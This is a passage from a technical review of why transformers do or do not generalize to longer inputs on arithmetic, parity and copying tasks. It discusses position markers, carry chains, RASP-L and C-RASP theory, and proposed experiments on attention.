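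| Answer | 41–50 symbols | 91–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol written once | 98 | 92 |
| Symbol repeated | 0 | 0 |
| Symbol repeated, with the correct length imposed | 93 | 90 |

The models that scored zero could find the right symbol but didn't stop writing it at the right point. Testing them only by exact match would have made this look like a failure to learn the task.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found something similar in the counting task. They gave trained models a start number, an end number and a partly written answer made of random numbers, then checked which token they predicted next. A model that has learned to count should add 1 to the last number, whatever came before it, and stop when it reaches the end number.

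The models added 1 almost perfectly, even at lengths beyond their training. But they sometimes stopped too early, and those trained only on short sequences didn't reliably stop at the end number in long ones.

Several results suggest, though, that knowing when to stop does not explain the gains on running parity. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested non-matching random words as markers and inserted each one into the answer themselves. Each inserted word signaled that another parity was due, yet the model still failed on long strings. Their attribution maps also showed that the model without markers lost track of the input after the 20th bit of a 40-bit string, long before it had to stop.

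Position lookup also includes keeping track of the next place, because a model has to know that it is writing the seventh parity in order to find the seventh bit. Markers solve both problems, tracking the place and finding the bit. The experiments don't show which was harder, but both are about position, not the parity rule.

### What the unmarked network contains

Markers are present during training as well as testing, so comparing models with and without them means comparing two different networks. The gains show that training with markers produces a method that works on longer problems. The network trained without markers may use the same summing method but look up the wrong positions, or it may have learned something else.

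For example, an unmarked model could learn a separate addition rule for each place. Ten such rules would cover 10-digit numbers but not an 11th digit. With markers, the model might learn a single rule that it can use at every place. Markers would then have changed the procedure as well as the lookup, and the third premise would be false.

Some evidence counts against completely separate rules for each place. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 3-digit sums where no number began with 5, though the digit appeared in other places. The model did surprisingly well on numbers that began with 5. A model with a separate rule for the hundreds place would have had no examples of a 5 there to learn from.

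Zhou, Bradley and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that the model learned one program for all the digits because that was the simplest program to represent. Tests on three-digit numbers are also weak evidence of how models handle 40-digit numbers. Still, the result makes it plausible that models without markers can use the same summing rule across digit places.

The misaligned sums also suggest that the procedure was present, because a model that correctly adds the wrong digits must have some general way to add. There is no such evidence for the FIRE models that failed on 40-digit sums without hints. These sums were within their training range, so the models may never have learned a complete procedure.

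More sceptically, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) proposed that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to calculations seen in training. If so, markers could help by making each step of a long problem resemble a step of a short one, without the model learning a general procedure.

For addition, these two descriptions are close. There are only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so a model that has memorized all of them and applies the right one at each place is using a correct procedure. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues respond to the sceptical view by arguing that the result depends on the task, because some calculations that are complicated for an ordinary computer are simple for a transformer. They agree that small errors will probably always limit how far models can generalize.

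### Carry chains are a different search problem

Models with index hints that wrote answers in ordinary order could add random 50-digit numbers but failed on the longest carry chains. Position lookup was the same as when answers were written in reverse, so the carry procedure was a second obstacle. Training on balanced carry lengths removed this obstacle without changing the hints.

Digit order also changed how hinted models learned. In experiments by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, accuracy on the training problems jumped suddenly when the digits were reversed but rose gradually when they were in ordinary order. The researchers interpret the jump as the moment when the model learns the right algorithm for addition, but some runs that had mastered their training problems still failed at 100 digits.

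In ordinary order, a model that already has the sum of every pair of digits must still find the nearest sum to the right that isn't 9. There is a carry if that sum is 10 or more.

This is a search for the nearest item of a certain kind, and it can fail even if the model finds every pair of digits correctly. Huang, Yang and colleagues studied a simpler version, where the task is to determine whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is b. If e stands for a sum of 9, b for a larger sum and a for a smaller one, this is the carry problem, read from the ones place toward the left.

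The researchers proved that their language C-RASP can't express this task, even with limited use of position. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols also failed to generalize to longer ones. RASP-L does allow the search, because its programs can select the latest position that passes a test. The two languages therefore lead to different predictions about whether the task should be easy, and the experimental result matches the prediction from C-RASP.

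Reversed answers avoid the search for a carry, since the previous written digit shows whether there was one. Dividing addition into finding digits and summing them therefore works well for reversed answers, but it leaves out the harder step of searching for a carry when answers are written in ordinary order.

### Which tasks does theory allow?

The formal framework of Huang, Yang and colleagues supports the distinction between lookup by content and lookup by position. It describes a Limit Transformer, an idealized network that works at every input length. To guarantee generalization, the researchers limit the distances that its attention may favour and require its position vectors to repeat after a fixed number of tokens. The vectors can therefore distinguish odd from even positions but not the 50th from the 150th.

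An induction head uses position only to look one token back, so the guarantee covers copying strings in which every symbol occurs only once.

It does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers. The proof divides the input between two people, giving Alice the first half and Bob the second. If a Limit Transformer meets both restrictions, about C × log N bits from Alice are enough for Bob to calculate the network's output for his half, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant for that network.

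Once the number is long enough, this is too little information for Bob to copy it. A random 100-digit number contains about 332 bits, and a 200-digit number contains twice as much, but doubling the length adds only C bits to Alice's message (with logarithms to base 2).

Addition has the same problem, because Bob would need Alice's digits to write the sum, even if he only had to add each pair of digits and ignore all carries. On this argument, the difficulty is in getting many separate digits from one part of the text to another, as the lookup explanation claims.

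The proof also suggests how markers help. Alice's message can be short because the network sorts the tokens it looks up into a fixed number of groups and needs only one summary for each group. Without markers, a distant 7 falls into the same group as any other 7 with similar neighbours. If each digit has its own marker, each marker can define a group, and that group's summary can contain the digit. This works until the markers run out, so a finite set can't cover every length, as the theorem requires.

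Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models behaved as the theory predicted. Copying was difficult only when symbols repeated. The researchers also tested 17 simple formal languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13, and the models generalized on all of these. They proved that no such programs exist for the other four.

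The theorem guarantees generalization to longer inputs for the tasks it covers, but it doesn't rule out generalization from n/2 to n tokens on other tasks. If no single method works at every length, the network that performs the task must become more complex as the inputs grow, for example by using more layers or greater precision. The theory also assumes learned absolute positions or no positional encoding, so it doesn't directly apply to relative encodings such as FIRE.

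### A test of the conjecture on generated tasks

The strongest evidence against the RASP-L account comes from Cheng, who generated 1,382 programs automatically and trained models on 137 of them. The inputs were strings of bits, and a search kept only the shortest program for each task. Cheng grouped the tasks by their programs' nesting depth, from one level to seven. Even when the correct output length was imposed, exact-match accuracy on longer inputs stayed at about zero in every group except the one with six levels, whose outputs contained more repeated symbols. In about 13% of cases, the models produced the right content but failed to stop.

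An important difference between this test and the conjecture is where the output is produced. A RASP program calculates its third output at the third position, where the third input is already available. Cheng's models wrote their output after the whole input, so they had to find the third position again before writing the third symbol.

Copying takes about the shortest program possible, one that returns its input unchanged. But a model that has to write the copy after reading the input needs a position lookup whenever symbols repeat, and any string of more than two bits contains repeats. The conjecture predicts failure on this task, so Cheng's low scores are partly expected.

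The generated programs could also use operations that RASP-L forbids. In the published code, positions are ordinary whole numbers that a program can add or multiply, and a position can use information from later positions. A short program in this language may therefore have no short equivalent in RASP-L.

If position lookup was the only remaining problem, markers should have helped. Cheng retrained the models with random English words as markers, and the results didn't change. This is a problem for the lookup explanation, but the test has weaknesses. The models were trained from scratch, as in the parity experiment where random words also failed. Each task had only 10,000 training examples, and 30,000 steps with 64 examples each would go through them about 192 times. Models trained this way may memorize their examples instead of learning to match the words.

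### Testing the network directly

Accuracy can't fully separate lookup failures from procedure failures, because both lookup and procedure have to work for an answer to be correct. The attribution maps from the parity experiments are closer to a direct test, since they show which input tokens influence each output. But this evidence is only observational, and the part of the network that fails to find the right bit could differ from the part that causes the wrong answer.

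However, a preliminary observation by Cheng suggests that attending to the right place is not always enough. In several cases, the model attended to the matching token but still wrote the wrong next token.

Changing what an unmarked model attends to would test the inference more directly. In a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits, researchers could find the attention heads that normally fetch the two digits to be added, then force those heads to attend to the correct digits in an 11-digit sum. If the answers become correct, the summing procedure was present and only the lookup had failed.

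The experiment would need two controls. In a 10-digit sum, forcing attention to the correct digits should do no harm, and forcing it to the wrong digits should produce the sum of those digits. Without these checks, a negative result could mean that the intervention had damaged the network. The test would be cleaner with a relative encoding, because learned absolute vectors mix position into the information that attention retrieves, so even the correct digit would carry an unfamiliar position.

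A simpler test for a model trained with hints is to make the hints disagree with the order of the digits. Given the prompt b4a2+a3b9=, a model that matches hints adds 4 to 9 and 2 to 3, which gives 63. A model that uses position reads the problem as 42 + 39 and answers 81.

A similar change could test the carry rule in reversed answers. In 57 + 42, the ones digits add up to 9, so the model writes 9 first. Suppose researchers replace this 9 with a 0 before the model continues. Under the RASP-L rule, a pair sum of 9 and a written 0 mean there was a carry, so the next digit should change from 9 to 0. A model that works out the carry from the original numbers would still write 9.

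These two changes need no access to the network's weights. To trace the mechanism, researchers could disable the heads that connect matching hints and check whether the model still adds correctly when the digits are directly in front of it. They could also use Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' method for extracting RASP programs from small trained transformers to compare models trained with and without hints. If both programs used the same steps to sum and carry, and differed only in how they found the digits, that would directly support the third premise.
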